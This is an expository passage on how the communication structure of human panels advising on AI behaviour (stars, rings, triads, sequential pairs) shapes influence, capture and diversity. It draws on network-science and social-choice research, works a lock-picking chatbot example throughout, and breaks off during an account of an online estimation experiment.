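# Communication Topology in Human Panels That Give Collective Guidance to AI

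## Public panels for AI and the paths by which participants hear one another

A public panel for AI is a group that a company, public body or campaign recruits to advise on how AI systems should behave or be used. Some panels advise governments. Others help write a constitution, the list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. In the Collective Constitutional AI pilot, for example, members of the public voted on statements. In 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was calling for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) describes the documents that encode a model's values as the point of highest leverage in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

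Who sits on a public panel for AI matters, and so does the panel's communication topology, which is the pattern of who receives whose views, in what order and through whom.

### One question, five arrangements

A hypothetical panel of twenty people is asked whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a front-door lock when a user asks, find out why the user wants to know, or refuse. One panelist is a locksmith, who believes that burglars rarely pick locks and that most people who ask have lost a key. Two others have come home to a burgled house and want the chatbot to refuse, even if very few of the people who ask are burglars.

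The twenty participants can each answer alone on a form, and the organiser can count the forms. Participants then can't sway or learn from one another, so the locksmith's knowledge shapes only one of the twenty votes, and the two burglary victims supply two more.

The organiser could instead collect the answers with their reasons and send everyone a summary before a second vote. This arrangement is a star, a network in which each participant is linked only to a central person or system, called the hub. Delphi studies, in which a coordinator returns anonymous feedback to the participants over several rounds, have this shape, as do panels in which an AI mediator gathers views and sends back a summary or a draft. The locksmith's point reaches the nineteen others only if the summary includes it, and if it doesn't, they can't tell that anything is missing. The summary could also omit the victims'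 objection or, less seriously, reduce it to a line about "some safety concerns".

In a decentralized network, every participant has the same number of links. Each might see the answers of four others, revise their own, and look again. After one round, a point made by a locksmith on the panel has reached four people, and it spreads further only if they repeat it. If participants exchange only votes, the others see her conclusion but not her reasons for it.

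If the twenty participants instead sit at four tables of five, the four people at the locksmith's table can hear her out and question her, but the other fifteen hear nothing of her point unless somebody passes it on. The seating plan also matters a good deal for the two victims, who could be two of the five voices at one table or one of five at two separate tables.

All twenty participants can also hold one open discussion. Anyone can reach everyone at once, but only one person can speak at a time. An hour gives each person three minutes if they share it equally, but nothing requires them to.

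The same twenty people, starting with the same opinions, could plausibly return five different recommendations depending on how they communicate. Real panels often combine arrangements (a form, then table discussions, then a plenary session), so the order of the steps is also part of the topology.

### Equal links and unequal influence

A panel's communication network, which shows who can hear whom, is easy to confuse with its influence network, which shows how much each person's view changes each other person's. Each link in the communication network is either present or absent, and an organiser can draw the network in advance. The influence network emerges only as people talk, so the organiser has to infer it from who changed their mind.

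Participants with equal links can have unequal influence. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the lock question from 0 (always refuse) to 10 (always explain). Ana starts at 2 and Ben at 8, and each hears the other's rating. In each exchange, Ana moves halfway towards Ben's rating, while Ben keeps his own. Ana reaches 5 after one exchange and 6.5 after two, and approaches 8 if they continue. Ben's influence weight, the share of the final view that comes from his starting view, is therefore 1, and Ana's is 0.

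In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) trace such differences to several sources. Some people persuade better, through status or argument, some talk more, and some, like Ben, yield less. When participants exchange only numbers, stubbornness is the main source that remains, and its effect is limited. In informal discussion, all of them can operate. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that an open discussion acts like a centralized network even though everyone in the room can hear everyone else. They study numerical estimates, where this concentration of influence can help or harm accuracy depending on the question. But talkativeness and stubbornness can affect a discussion even when there is no right answer, so their argument about centralization should also hold for the lock question. It may hold more strongly there, since nobody can settle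 the argument by looking something up.

### How to measure centralization

Centralization is the degree to which links, or influence, run through one person. The standard measure comes from the sociologist Linton Freeman. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, begins with a score for how central each person is, the simplest being the number of other people with whom that person has a direct link. Take the most central person's score, subtract each other person's score from it, and add up the gaps. Then divide by the largest sum of gaps that any network of the same size could have:

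$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c(p^*) - c(p_i)\right]}{\max \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c(p^*) - c(p_i)\right]}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $c(p_i)$ is the centrality of person $i$, and $c(p^*)$ is the highest centrality in the network. The result ranges from 0, when everyone is equally central, to 1, when one person dominates completely.

In a star of five, the hub has four links and each of the others has one, so there are four gaps of 3, which sum to 12. Freeman proves that the star has the largest possible sum, which for counts of links is $n^2 - 3n + 2$, or 12 when $n$ is 5. The centralization of the star is therefore 12/12 = 1. In a ring of five, everyone has two links, so every gap is zero and the centralization is 0/12 = 0.

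Between those extremes, the result depends on what "central" means. Freeman measures it by number of links, by closeness (how few steps separate a person from everyone else), and by betweenness (how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others). He connects betweenness with control, because a person between others can withhold or distort what passes through. In a chain of five people, the middle person has two links, the same as each neighbour, and the centralization by links is only 0.17. The centralization by betweenness is about 0.42, because everything that passes from one half of the chain to the other goes through the middle person. Betweenness is probably more useful than the number of links for anyone worried about who steers a panel.

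Centralization based on a count of links is 0 for four of the five arrangements: people answering alone, who have no links, a ring, four separate tables of five, and a room where everyone hears everyone. Yet a remark travels very differently in each. The star has a centralization of 1 only if the map includes the hub. If an organiser maps only the twenty participants and leaves out the office or AI system that writes the summaries, the map will show twenty unconnected points, with a centralization of 0.

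### Accuracy, diversity and capture

Topology could affect a panel's result in many ways. Three of them recur in the evidence.

Accuracy on a factual question is closeness to the truth. Diversity is the range of distinct views that remains among the participants and in the panel's final output. Capture is a shift of the result towards some people's views because of their position in the process, rather than their numbers or their reasons. For example, a panel that follows the first speaker because she spoke first has been captured, while a panel won over by a locksmith's explanation of how burglars work has been persuaded. In principle, one way to tell the two apart is to run the process again with the same people in different positions, because good reasons should still persuade the panel after the change.

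*The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022), a review of research on collective problem-solving and the wisdom of crowds, notes that groups sometimes become more accurate while their members' information becomes less diverse. This does little harm on a question of fact, where the views lost are wrong guesses, but on the lock question a view that disappears may be one that a tenth of the public firmly holds.

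Accuracy is hard to define when the question concerns values. As Centola points out, research on the wisdom of crowds assumes that a correct answer exists and that the right way of combining guesses can find it. Experimenters can then score each arrangement against that answer, and participants can sometimes use the scores too. In *The Wisdom of the Network*, Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues (2018) had groups of twelve estimate the correlation in scatter plots over twenty rounds. When participants saw everyone's past performance and could choose whom to follow, the better estimators gained influence, and the group averages had 18 percent less error than in fixed networks. In simulations, as the researchers made the performance scores noisier, the adaptive networks' results fell to the level of people working alone. A panel on chatbot refusals has no such scores, so although its members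 may still follow someone, they will have to choose by confidence, fluency or likeability.

For value questions, then, accuracy has to mean fidelity to the views participants would hold on reflection. Nobody can observe those views directly, but an evaluator can ask participants privately, some weeks later, whether they still stand by what the panel said in their name. Their answers are useful but not decisive, because the process being tested may also have shaped them.

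There are two other partial substitutes for an answer key. An evaluator can check whether participants ended up with correct beliefs about the relevant facts, such as how burglars get in or how easy it already is to find lock-picking guides. These questions have right answers, so experiments on estimation apply to them fairly directly. But a panel can get every fact right and still split over how much inconvenience to honest users is worth accepting to prevent a burglary. The evaluator can also compare the panel's conclusions with a survey of the wider population. A large gap might be a sign of capture or an unrepresentative sample, but it might equally mean that the panel spent two days learning things the population has not heard, in which case closing the gap would defeat the purpose of having a panel. The substitutes can conflict, so a claim that some topology gives "better" results on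 a value question is hard to assess without knowing which of them it relies on.

### The MIT experiments

The study of communication topology began in the laboratory with a question about efficiency. In 1948 the psychologist Alex Bavelas proposed that people who are more central in a communication network tend to have more influence over the group. His students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then tested the idea. The fullest account is Leavitt's doctoral thesis (1949), *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*.

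Leavitt sorted one hundred undergraduates into twenty groups of five and seated each group around a partitioned table, where members could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. He blocked some of the slots to create a circle (a ring), a chain, a Y, or a wheel (a star), with five groups in each. Every player held a card with five symbols out of a possible six, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to identify the shared symbol, and every member had to learn the answer. Each group played fifteen rounds and then filled in a questionnaire.

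The circle groups never settled on a procedure and mostly sent messages until an answer turned up. In theory they should have been the quickest, since Leavitt calculated that they could finish in three steps of simultaneous messages, the minimum for any group of five. The wheel groups usually had a routine by the fourth or fifth round, with four messages going in to the centre and four coming out. Eight is the fewest messages that can solve the problem in any pattern, and all five wheel groups achieved it.

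| Pattern | Centralization by links | Fewest messages in a correct round (mean) | Fastest correct round, seconds (mean) | Errors over 15 rounds (median) | Enjoyment of own job, 0–100 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 19.6 | 50.4 | 14 | 65.6 |
| Chain | 0.17 | 11.2 | 53.2 | 5 | 62.3 |
| Y | 0.58 | 9.8 | 35.4 | 1 | 58.4 |
| Wheel | 1 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 4 | 46.7 |

The differences between the circle and the wheel in number of messages, fastest round and enjoyment are statistically significant. For total errors, only the difference between the circle and the Y is significant. Typical round times, unlike the fastest, varied too much to support any conclusion.

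A person's position within a pattern also mattered. Of the twenty-five people in wheel groups, twenty-three named the person at the centre as leader and none named anyone else, although that person differed from the others only in having a seat with more open slots. Circle members scattered their choices over all five positions. Enjoyment in the wheel also varied widely by seat. People at the centre rated their job at 97 on average, while the averages for the four outer seats ran from 20 to 42.5. Leavitt attributed these differences to independence. A person who can reach the others only through the centre can do little except send in a card and accept what comes back.

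That acceptance caused problems when the central player was wrong. In one wheel group, the central player mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on as such, and the group struggled for several rounds. Circle groups made more errors but corrected about 61 percent of them, compared with about 37 percent in chain groups. Leavitt considered this difference possible but not established.

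He also noticed how a useful shortcut spread. Since there were only six symbols, a player could save time by writing down the one he lacked instead of the five he had. Someone thought of this in two circle groups, and all five members of each group adopted it. Someone also thought of it in four wheel groups, but only one of those groups adopted it in full, and in at least one wheel group a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. The numbers are tiny, but this is the most relevant result for organisers whose panels communicate through a hub.

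The efficiency findings don't carry over much to questions about values. Leavitt's players each held part of a single answer, and the person at the centre only had to put the parts together. The person at the centre of a panel on chatbot refusals receives conflicting views and has to decide which to keep. The findings on leadership and satisfaction seem to carry over better, because they came from players' positions in the network rather than from the symbol task, though the evidence comes from students who worked in groups of five for less than an hour.

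Other researchers extended the design through the 1950s and 1960s, but their results often contradicted one another. Freeman quotes a 1968 review in which Burgess concluded that "the research has not produced consistent and cumulative results". The second part of *Centrality in social networks* (Freeman, Roeder and Mulholland, 1979) repeated the MIT experiments to compare three kinds of centrality measure, based on links, betweenness and closeness. Two of the three had a demonstrable effect on how individuals responded.

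## The mathematics of influence in a group

In Leavitt's experiments, a piece of information either reached a player or didn't, but opinions can also change by degrees. A person who wants a chatbot to be very cautious may soften a little after listening to a friend, then pass the softened view on to somebody else. The usual mathematical description of this process is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot set out in 1974.

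### Repeated averaging

Everyone in the DeGroot model begins with a number, which might be an estimate of a fact or a rating of how an AI system should behave. Everyone also has a fixed way of dividing attention among the people they hear, usually including themselves. In each round they all replace their number with the average of the numbers they hear, weighted by attention, and in the next round they average again. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the rule as

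$$p(t) = T\,p(t-1)$$

Here $p(t)$ lists everyone's views after $t$ rounds, and the entry $T_{ij}$ in the table $T$ is the share of attention that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each row of $T$ adds up to 1.

If attention runs from every person to every other, directly or through intermediaries, the views nearly always settle on a single number. (One exception is a pair who each adopt the other's view completely, and so swap places for ever. It is enough for one person to give some weight to their own current view.) The number they settle on is a weighted average of the starting views:

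$$p(\infty) = \sum_i s_i\,p_i(0), \qquad \text{where} \quad s_i = \sum_j T_{ji}\,s_j \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i s_i = 1$$

The number $s_i$ is person $i$'s influence weight. The middle equation means that attention from influential people counts for more than attention from people nobody listens to. The weights are defined in terms of one another, but the equations have exactly one solution, so anyone who knows the table of attention can work out the weights before the discussion begins.

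Suppose five people rate how cautious an assistant should be, from 0 to 100. Their initial ratings are 90, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with a mean of 46. In a star, the person at 90 is the hub. She gives half of her attention to her own rating and an eighth to each of the other four ratings. The other four people each give half to their own rating and half to hers. In a ring, the five sit in the order listed, and each person gives half to their own rating and a quarter to each neighbour's.

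| Starting rating | Star, after round 1 | Star, after round 2 | Ring, after round 1 | Ring, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (hub of the star) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| 20 | 55 | 58.8 | 40 | 43.1 |
| 30 | 60 | 61.3 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 | 65 | 63.8 | 40 | 41.9 |
| 50 | 70 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| Range | 15 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20.6 |
| Mean | 62.5 | 62.5 | 46 | 46 |

The star settles at 62.5 and the ring at 46. In the star, the hub's influence weight is half of her own weight plus half of everybody else's combined, so $s = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The other four share the remaining half, an eighth each. The hub contributes 45 to the result and the other four together contribute 17.5. In the ring, everyone has a weight of one fifth.

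The shift to 62.5 is purely capture, because nobody in the star argued better than anybody in the ring. If one of the others had sat at the centre, with the same listening habits, the group would have settled at 36.25, 40, 43.75 or 47.5.

The star also loses diversity faster. The ratings start 70 points apart, and after one round they are 15 apart in the star and 32.5 apart in the ring. By then, the four people in the star who started at 50 or below are all at 55 or above. The ring's figure depends on the seating. It ranges from 17.5, when the people who start at 20 and 30 sit on either side of the person who starts at 90, to 40, when the people who start at 40 and 50 sit there. The seating doesn't change the ring's final rating of 46.

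In the second round, the hub hears four ratings between 55 and 70. Half the weight in each comes from her own earlier rating of 90, so she might wrongly conclude that the others roughly agreed with her from the start. People in the DeGroot model don't correct for hearing their own opinions repeated back to them, and Golub and Jackson treat this as the model's main departure from full rationality.

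The model predicts that any connected group will eventually agree completely. That is too strong for a panel on values, because real people can refuse to move, like Ben in the lock example. Most panels also stop after a few rounds, so the number of rounds partly determines how much disagreement is left to report. If a panel is split into separate tables, each table agrees on its own number and the differences between tables remain.

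### When a large group finds the truth

Golub and Jackson asked when such naive averaging leads a large group to the right answer. They assume that each person's starting view equals the truth plus an error, and that the errors are independent and average zero. The errors also can't be vanishingly small, which rules out groups that succeed only because somebody already knew the answer. Under these assumptions, everyone's final view converges on the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

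The reason is simple. Independent errors cancel in an average over many people, but an error that keeps a fixed share of the average can't cancel, however many people join. If all the starting errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the final view has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For the five people above, this is 0.45σ in the ring and 0.56σ in the star, a modest difference. With 101 people, it is 0.10σ in the ring and 0.50σ in the star, because the hub keeps her weight of one half at any group size. A star of 101 people is therefore about as accurate as the average of four people's independent answers.

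If all links run both ways and everyone divides attention equally among their neighbours, an organiser can easily spot an excessive weight, since a person's influence is proportional to their number of links. In that case, the only obstacle to accuracy is a person who keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows.

When people divide their attention unequally, counting links can be a badly misleading way to judge influence. Golub and Jackson give the example of a line of people who each listen mostly to the person in front. If everyone gives 80 percent of their attention to the person ahead and 20 percent to the person behind, and the person at the head keeps 80 percent for herself, then in a long line her influence weight is about three quarters, even though only one other person hears her directly. She is influential because the second person is, and the second person is influential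 because the third is.

A small group can make the collective judgment inaccurate, just as a single hub can, if everyone outside gives it a minimum share of attention, directly or through others. A similar effect appeared in laboratory games where a well-connected minority won the vote. Golub and Jackson also prove that the collective judgment will be accurate if both no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives out and small groups spread some of their attention over nearly everyone else.

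Quick agreement is no evidence of accuracy. If everyone gives all their attention to one person, they agree at once because they all adopt that person's view, including its errors. A group whose members each keep 99 percent of their attention for their own view and spread the rest evenly approaches the truth, but slowly. An organiser who sees a panel converge within an hour can therefore infer something about how closely its members listen to one another, but very little about whether they're right.

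The assumption that errors average zero is important. Suppose all the members of a panel have read the same alarming article and overestimate some risk by 20 points. Even if every influence weight were tiny, the panel would still converge on an estimate 20 points too high. No pattern of links can correct this, because any weighted average of the starting estimates contains the same error.

A question of values has no true answer for errors to average around, so the theorem doesn't apply to accuracy on such questions. The influence weights still apply, because the arithmetic is the same for ratings as for guesses. For a panel on values, the largest influence weight is best read as a measure of how vulnerable the panel is to capture.

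### When a hub helps

The case against hubs weakens if the starting estimates are lopsided. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe a group with one number, $w$, for how centralized its influence is:

$$\text{group view} = w \times \text{hub's view} + (1 - w) \times \text{mean of all views}$$

At $w = 0$ everyone counts equally, and at $w = 1$ the hub decides alone. The star of five has $w = 0.375$, since 0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 46 = 62.5. The hub's influence weight is higher, at 0.5, because she also counts for a fifth of the mean. The star's communication network has a centralization of 1, so a map of links alone would greatly overstate her control over the result.

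The value of $w$ depends heavily on how the hub weighs her own view against the others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, an earlier version of the study, calculate $w$ for a star whose hub gives equal weight to every view, including her own. The result is $(n-2)/(3n-2)$, which is 0.23 for five people and approaches one third in large groups. The five would then settle at 56.2 instead of 62.5, purely because the hub gave her own rating a fifth of the weight instead of half.

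To see how a hub could help, treat the five numbers as guesses at a fact and suppose the true answer is 35. The mean is 46, which is off by 11, mostly because of the person at 90. Now choose the hub at random, keeping the weights of the original star. The group has a three in five chance of ending closer to the truth than the mean. It settles at 36.25, 40 or 43.75 if the hub is the person at 20, 30 or 40, and it does worse than the mean if the hub is the person at 50 or 90.

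Estimates of positive quantities often have this shape, with most guesses low and a few absurdly high. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The mean follows the absurd guesses, but a random hub is unlikely to be one of the few people who made them, and she pulls the group back towards the ordinary range. Almaatouq and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the chance that the centralized group of $n$ people comes closer to the truth $\theta$:

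$$\Omega_n \;\ge\; \sup_{\beta > \theta/(1-w)} F(\beta)\left(1 - F(n\beta)^{\,n-1}\right)$$

$F(x)$ is the probability that a single guess is at most $x$. The first factor is the chance that the hub's guess is moderate, at most $\beta$. The second is the chance that at least one of the others guesses above $n\beta$, which alone pushes the mean above $\beta$. If both happen, the mean is too high, and the hub's influence lowers it without taking it below the truth.

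In simulations with 50 people and $w$ at one third, the hub tended to help when estimates were widely spread or too high, and to do harm when they were tightly clustered and too low. The same study's reanalysis of four sets of experiments found a similar dependence on how the estimates were distributed.

A random hub can bring the group closer to the truth than the mean in most cases without reducing the average error. In the example with a truth of 35, the group misses by 1.25, 5 and 8.75 under the three hubs that beat the mean, and by 12.5 and 27.5 under the other two. The average miss is 11, the same as the mean's. It can never be smaller than the mean's, because the results under the five possible hubs average out to the mean. A random hub therefore makes small gains likely but brings an occasional large loss. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of structures depends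 on how one scores errors.

The argument holds only if the question has a correct answer. It discounts the person at 90, which is sensible if 90 is a mistake. But if the numbers are ratings of caution, 90 may be a considered conviction. In that case, "the hub prevents the group from being swayed by extreme members" means that a minority loses its share of influence over the result.

### Speaking in turn and hearing it first

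In the DeGroot model, everyone speaks at once. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) simulates groups of three whose members take turns. One person states a number, and each listener moves some fraction of the way towards it before the next person speaks. When members were equally skilled at the task, the groups did best if everyone moved about a fifth of the way towards each speaker's number. When one member was much better than the other two, the groups did best if those two moved nine tenths of the way towards her number and she ignored theirs.

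Under this rule the order of speaking matters even if everyone is equally open to everyone else. Suppose each of the five raters speaks once, and each time the listeners move a fifth of the way toward the speaker's current rating. If the person at 90 speaks first and the others follow in the order 20, 30, 40, 50, the final ratings average 48.3. If she speaks last, after the others have spoken in the same order, they average 41.5. By then the others have pulled her rating down to 56, so they never hear 90.

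Moussaïd and colleagues found instead that late speakers gained an advantage over a long series of discussions. Their simulated people learned whom to trust by checking each other's stated estimates against the correct answers. Late speakers had time to absorb what the others knew, so they looked more reliable than they were and gained influence. A panel on values has no correct answers to check against, so the early speakers' advantage seems more relevant, but both results come from simulations, not from observing real discussions.

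Many members of an AI panel also arrive with no view on the question, whereas everyone in DeGroot's model starts with one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends the model to include people who start without a view. In this version, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear of the matter through them. The opening briefing therefore matters a good deal for a panel. If nineteen of twenty panelists have never thought about lock-picking guides and one speaker introduces the subject to all of them, that speaker starts with most of the influence, however the panelists are linked afterwards.

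### Groups of three

A panel often has to choose a policy rather than a number, and there may be no sensible way to average "refuse" with "explain". Several researchers, many of them working with Ashish Goel at Stanford, have studied procedures that build a large group's choice from many small conversations. In their models, each person has an ideal option, and the best option for the group is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideal.

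On a line, the best option is the median, which has the smallest total distance to the raters. For the five raters, the median is 40 and its total distance is 90. The mean, 46, has a total of 96, and the star's 62.5 has a total of 137.5, about one and a half times the minimum. An option's distortion is its total distance divided by the smallest possible total, so the best option has a distortion of 1.

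*Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) uses groups of three, or triads. Everyone starts with one token. In each round the organiser draws three tokens at random, and their holders meet. One of them proposes an opinion, the three vote on whether they prefer it to the current favourite, and they repeat this until two of them agree to stop. They then give their tokens to the participant whose opinion they chose, who need not be one of the three. The process ends when one participant holds all the tokens, and that participant's opinion becomes the panel's decision.

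The guarantee is strong. With $n$ participants, the procedure needs on the order of $n \log^2 n$ meetings, so the number per person grows only very slowly. With high probability, the distortion of the result is at most

$$1 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right)$$

which approaches 1 as the group grows. Goel and Lee also prove that nobody can gain by voting dishonestly so long as the others are honest.

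Pairs can't match this. Goel and Lee prove that, under mild conditions on how two people reach a decision, no sequence of two-person meetings can guarantee a distortion below 9/8, even on a line and with unlimited meetings. Two people who treat each other as equals have to compromise even if one of them is extreme, whereas in a triad the other two can outvote an extreme member. When the people at 90, 20 and 30 meet, for instance, the result is 30.

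Three assumptions limit how well this result applies to a panel on values. First, participants must know one another's opinions well enough to pass tokens to someone who is absent. Second, nobody changes their mind, so the procedure finds the median of participants' initial opinions. Goel and Lee point out that after a real exchange of reasons, one would want the median of the revised opinions. Third, the opinions must form a median graph, in which for any three positions there is exactly one point that lies on a shortest path between each pair. Lines, grids and trees are all median graphs.

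That can easily fail, even in the lock question, where "refuse", "ask why" and "explain" look like three points on a line. Suppose one member of a triad prefers explaining, then asking, then refusing. Another prefers asking, then refusing, then explaining. The third prefers refusing and considers asking the worst option, since burglars will lie. Two of the three prefer explaining to asking, two prefer asking to refusing, and two prefer refusing to explaining. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the triad has no stable answer to report.

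### Votes after small-group talk

Groups of three also help when participants choose from a fixed list. A ballot records which option people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 51 people are almost indifferent but lean slightly towards option X, while 49 people regard Y as ideal. X wins the vote. If the two options are 2 units apart, people's distances from X total about 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 and their distances from Y total about 51, so the distortion is nearly 3. Without discussion, a rule that uses only people's rankings cannot guarantee a distortion below 3 if it is deterministic, or below 2.11 if it uses chance.

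*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) examines whether conversation can beat those limits. Randomly drawn groups each compare two options and report a winner, and the organiser picks the option that wins the most contests. If each group reports the option with the smaller total distance to its members, groups of three are enough to lower the guarantee to 2.78. In the example, one person who loves Y will persuade two who barely mind, so about 87 percent of random groups of three report Y. In a version where strength of feeling only raises the odds of winning the argument, groups of four lower the guarantee to 1.91.

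The guarantee depends on each table comparing only two options. If every table may choose from the whole list, the guarantee can stay at 3 for any fixed table size. Goel and colleagues describe a case in which one compromise suits everyone tolerably well, but every possible table has a favourite that is slightly better for its own members and much worse for everybody else. Each table reports its favourite, so the compromise never reaches the final count. Organisers who ask each table for "your group's top recommendation" run a similar risk.

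Randomly drawn pairs of people do poorly under the same rules, with a guarantee of about 4.41. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) improves on this by choosing who meets whom. For each pair of options, the organiser matches as many people as possible with somebody who prefers the other option, and each matched pair talks. The guarantee then improves to 3, or to 2 when there are only two options.

All of these results assume that people convey the strength of their preferences honestly in conversation, and that stronger preferences sway the outcome more. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantees get worse as the outcome depends less on strength of preference, approaching those of letting a randomly chosen person decide. The assumption would fail if a panelist with a mild preference swayed the outcome by talking a lot, or if a panelist feigned a strong preference. Experiments are needed to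 test whether it holds in real conversations.

### A chain of pairs

Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, also use pairs, but give each pair a draft to work from. The first draft is one person's ideal option. In each round, the organiser draws two people at random and shows them the current draft. If they agree on something else, that becomes the new draft; otherwise the current one stands.

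The mathematics assumes that the two reach the Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximises the product of their gains over the existing draft. On a median graph, this is the median of their two ideals and the draft. The draft therefore acts as the third member of a triad, which partly explains why the method works well despite using pairs.

The new draft may not be anyone's ideal. Suppose a panel is deciding how much detail the chatbot gives about lock-picking and how many questions it asks first, each on a scale from 0 to 10. One person wants (9, 6), another wants (3, 1), and the current draft is (5, 8). Taking the median of the three values on each scale gives (5, 6), which neither person had in mind but both prefer to the draft. Fain and colleagues consider this the method's main practical advantage, because the organiser doesn't have to list the options in advance.

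On median graphs, the expected distortion approaches a limit of at most 1.208. It falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which takes a sample of at most 20 people, no matter how large the population. No method that must pick some participant's ideal can guarantee better than 2, and a single round of bargaining from one person's ideal can't guarantee better than 1.316. The result is always Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option is liked at least as much by everyone and more by someone, and honesty is again an equilibrium. On spaces that aren't median graphs, the guarantee weakens to 3.

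These are averages, and any one run can end badly because the draft never settles. A formula from later work on the same process gives the long-run odds for the five raters. The draft is at 40 about 38 percent of the time, at 30 or 50 about 25 percent each, and at 20 or 90 about 6 percent each, for an average distortion of 1.17. The person at 90 gets her preferred draft about one time in seventeen, compared with one in five if the organiser picked a person by lot.

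In a chain of pairs, members' influence depends on when they take part. On a line, the median of two ideals and a draft always lies between the two ideals. If the members of the last pair want 20 and 30, the panel's decision will be somewhere from 20 to 30, whatever the earlier pairs did. Random selection keeps this fair, whereas an organiser who chose the last pair could largely choose the outcome. Running several chains in parallel and comparing their results would show how much depended on the draw. It would also preserve some diversity in the output, which a single chain reduces to one option.

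### Deference to the draft

People who revise a text often change less of it than they would like. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) gives the example of a research lab where the professor drafts a shared rule and pairs of students then revise it. A student who would have written something quite different may make only a small edit, because a large one takes effort and might seem confrontational.

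Tu and Goel add this anchoring to the chain of pairs. Before bargaining, each person shifts their position a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the current draft. With $U$ and $V$ as the two ideals and $O_{t-1}$ as the draft, the new draft is

$$O_t = (1-\lambda)\,\text{median}(U, V, O_{t-1}) + \lambda\,O_{t-1}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the original process, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ each pair makes only a fifth of the change it otherwise would.

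With anchoring, the starting draft affects the result for longer. Suppose two runs use the same sequence of pairs, but one starts from the lowest point of the scale and the other from the highest. Without anchoring, the expected gap between them after nine rounds is at most 0.2 percent of the scale. With anchoring at $\lambda = 0.8$, it is between 13 and 39 percent. Expecting a good result within nine rounds therefore assumes that people feel free to rewrite what they're given.

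In the long run, anchoring does no harm and may help. Tu and Goel prove that, for any fixed population, the expected total distance never rises as $\lambda$ increases, although the worst case over all populations stays at $(1+\sqrt{2})/2$, or about 1.207. With smaller steps, no single pair can move the draft far, so it stays near a balance point where pushes in the two directions cancel. This point need not be the median. For the five raters, it is about 42.3, between the median of 40 and the mean of 46, with a distortion of only 1.03. Strong anchoring would eventually keep their draft close to this point, while without anchoring the draft would keep jumping between 20 and 90.

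A panel with only a weekend to work will probably finish before the later stability sets in. The first draft's influence fades slowly, so whoever wrote it, whether an organiser or an AI system, keeps some influence that counting links would not reveal. The analysis covers only a single scale and assumes that everyone is equally deferential. Tu and Goel leave unequal deference as an open problem. If people do differ, those who defer least to the text would presumably move it furthest on their turns, the same advantage Ben had over Ana.

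## Experiments in which groups estimate facts

In the averaging models, people's estimates converge when they see one another's, and the group's average moves only if some people carry more weight than others. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied this process in an influential experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked twelve groups of twelve people six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. On two questions, participants saw all twelve estimates before revising their own. On another two they saw only the average, and on the last two they saw no information about the group's estimates. The estimates became less diverse without a matching gain in accuracy, according to *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017).

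In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) reanalysed the same data on a logarithmic scale, which stops a few enormous guesses from dominating. When participants saw no one else's estimates, neither the spread nor the centre of the guesses changed. When they saw all twelve estimates, the spread shrank by about a third and the centre didn't move. When they saw only the average, the spread shrank by a similar amount, but the centre rose because a few very high guesses had pulled the average above the typical guess.

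So on the questions where people saw every estimate, the main harm was that the group looked much more reliable than it was. The border is 734 km long, and the typical independent guess was 302 km. Twelve people who have settled on about 300 km are no more wrong as a group than they were before, but an organiser who takes their agreement as a sign of knowledge will trust them too much.

People also varied in how they responded, from ignoring the others' estimates to adopting them almost entirely. Madirolas and de Polavieja averaged only the estimates of people who had resisted changing theirs, choosing the cut-off without using the correct answer, and got 714 km for the border. That is impressive, though they use this question to illustrate the method. On a question of values, the same method would make the result depend only on the people least willing to listen.

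### A star against a network of equals

Lorenz and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same information, so their experiment couldn't show whether topology matters. Becker, Brackbill and Centola varied the topology. They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to groups of 40. In thirteen groups, everyone had links to four others. Another thirteen groups were stars, in which the hub saw the average answer of the other 39 and the 39 saw only the hub's answer. In eight control groups, nobody saw anyone else's answers.

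Some groups estimated quantities from photographs, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Others estimated percentages, such as the share of people in a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone, saw the average answer of the people they were linked to, revised, saw the new average and revised again. They exchanged no reasons. The screen looked the same in both kinds of network, so the 39 people around the hub of a star could not tell from it that their "average" was one person's guess, and any extra influence the hub had came from its position.

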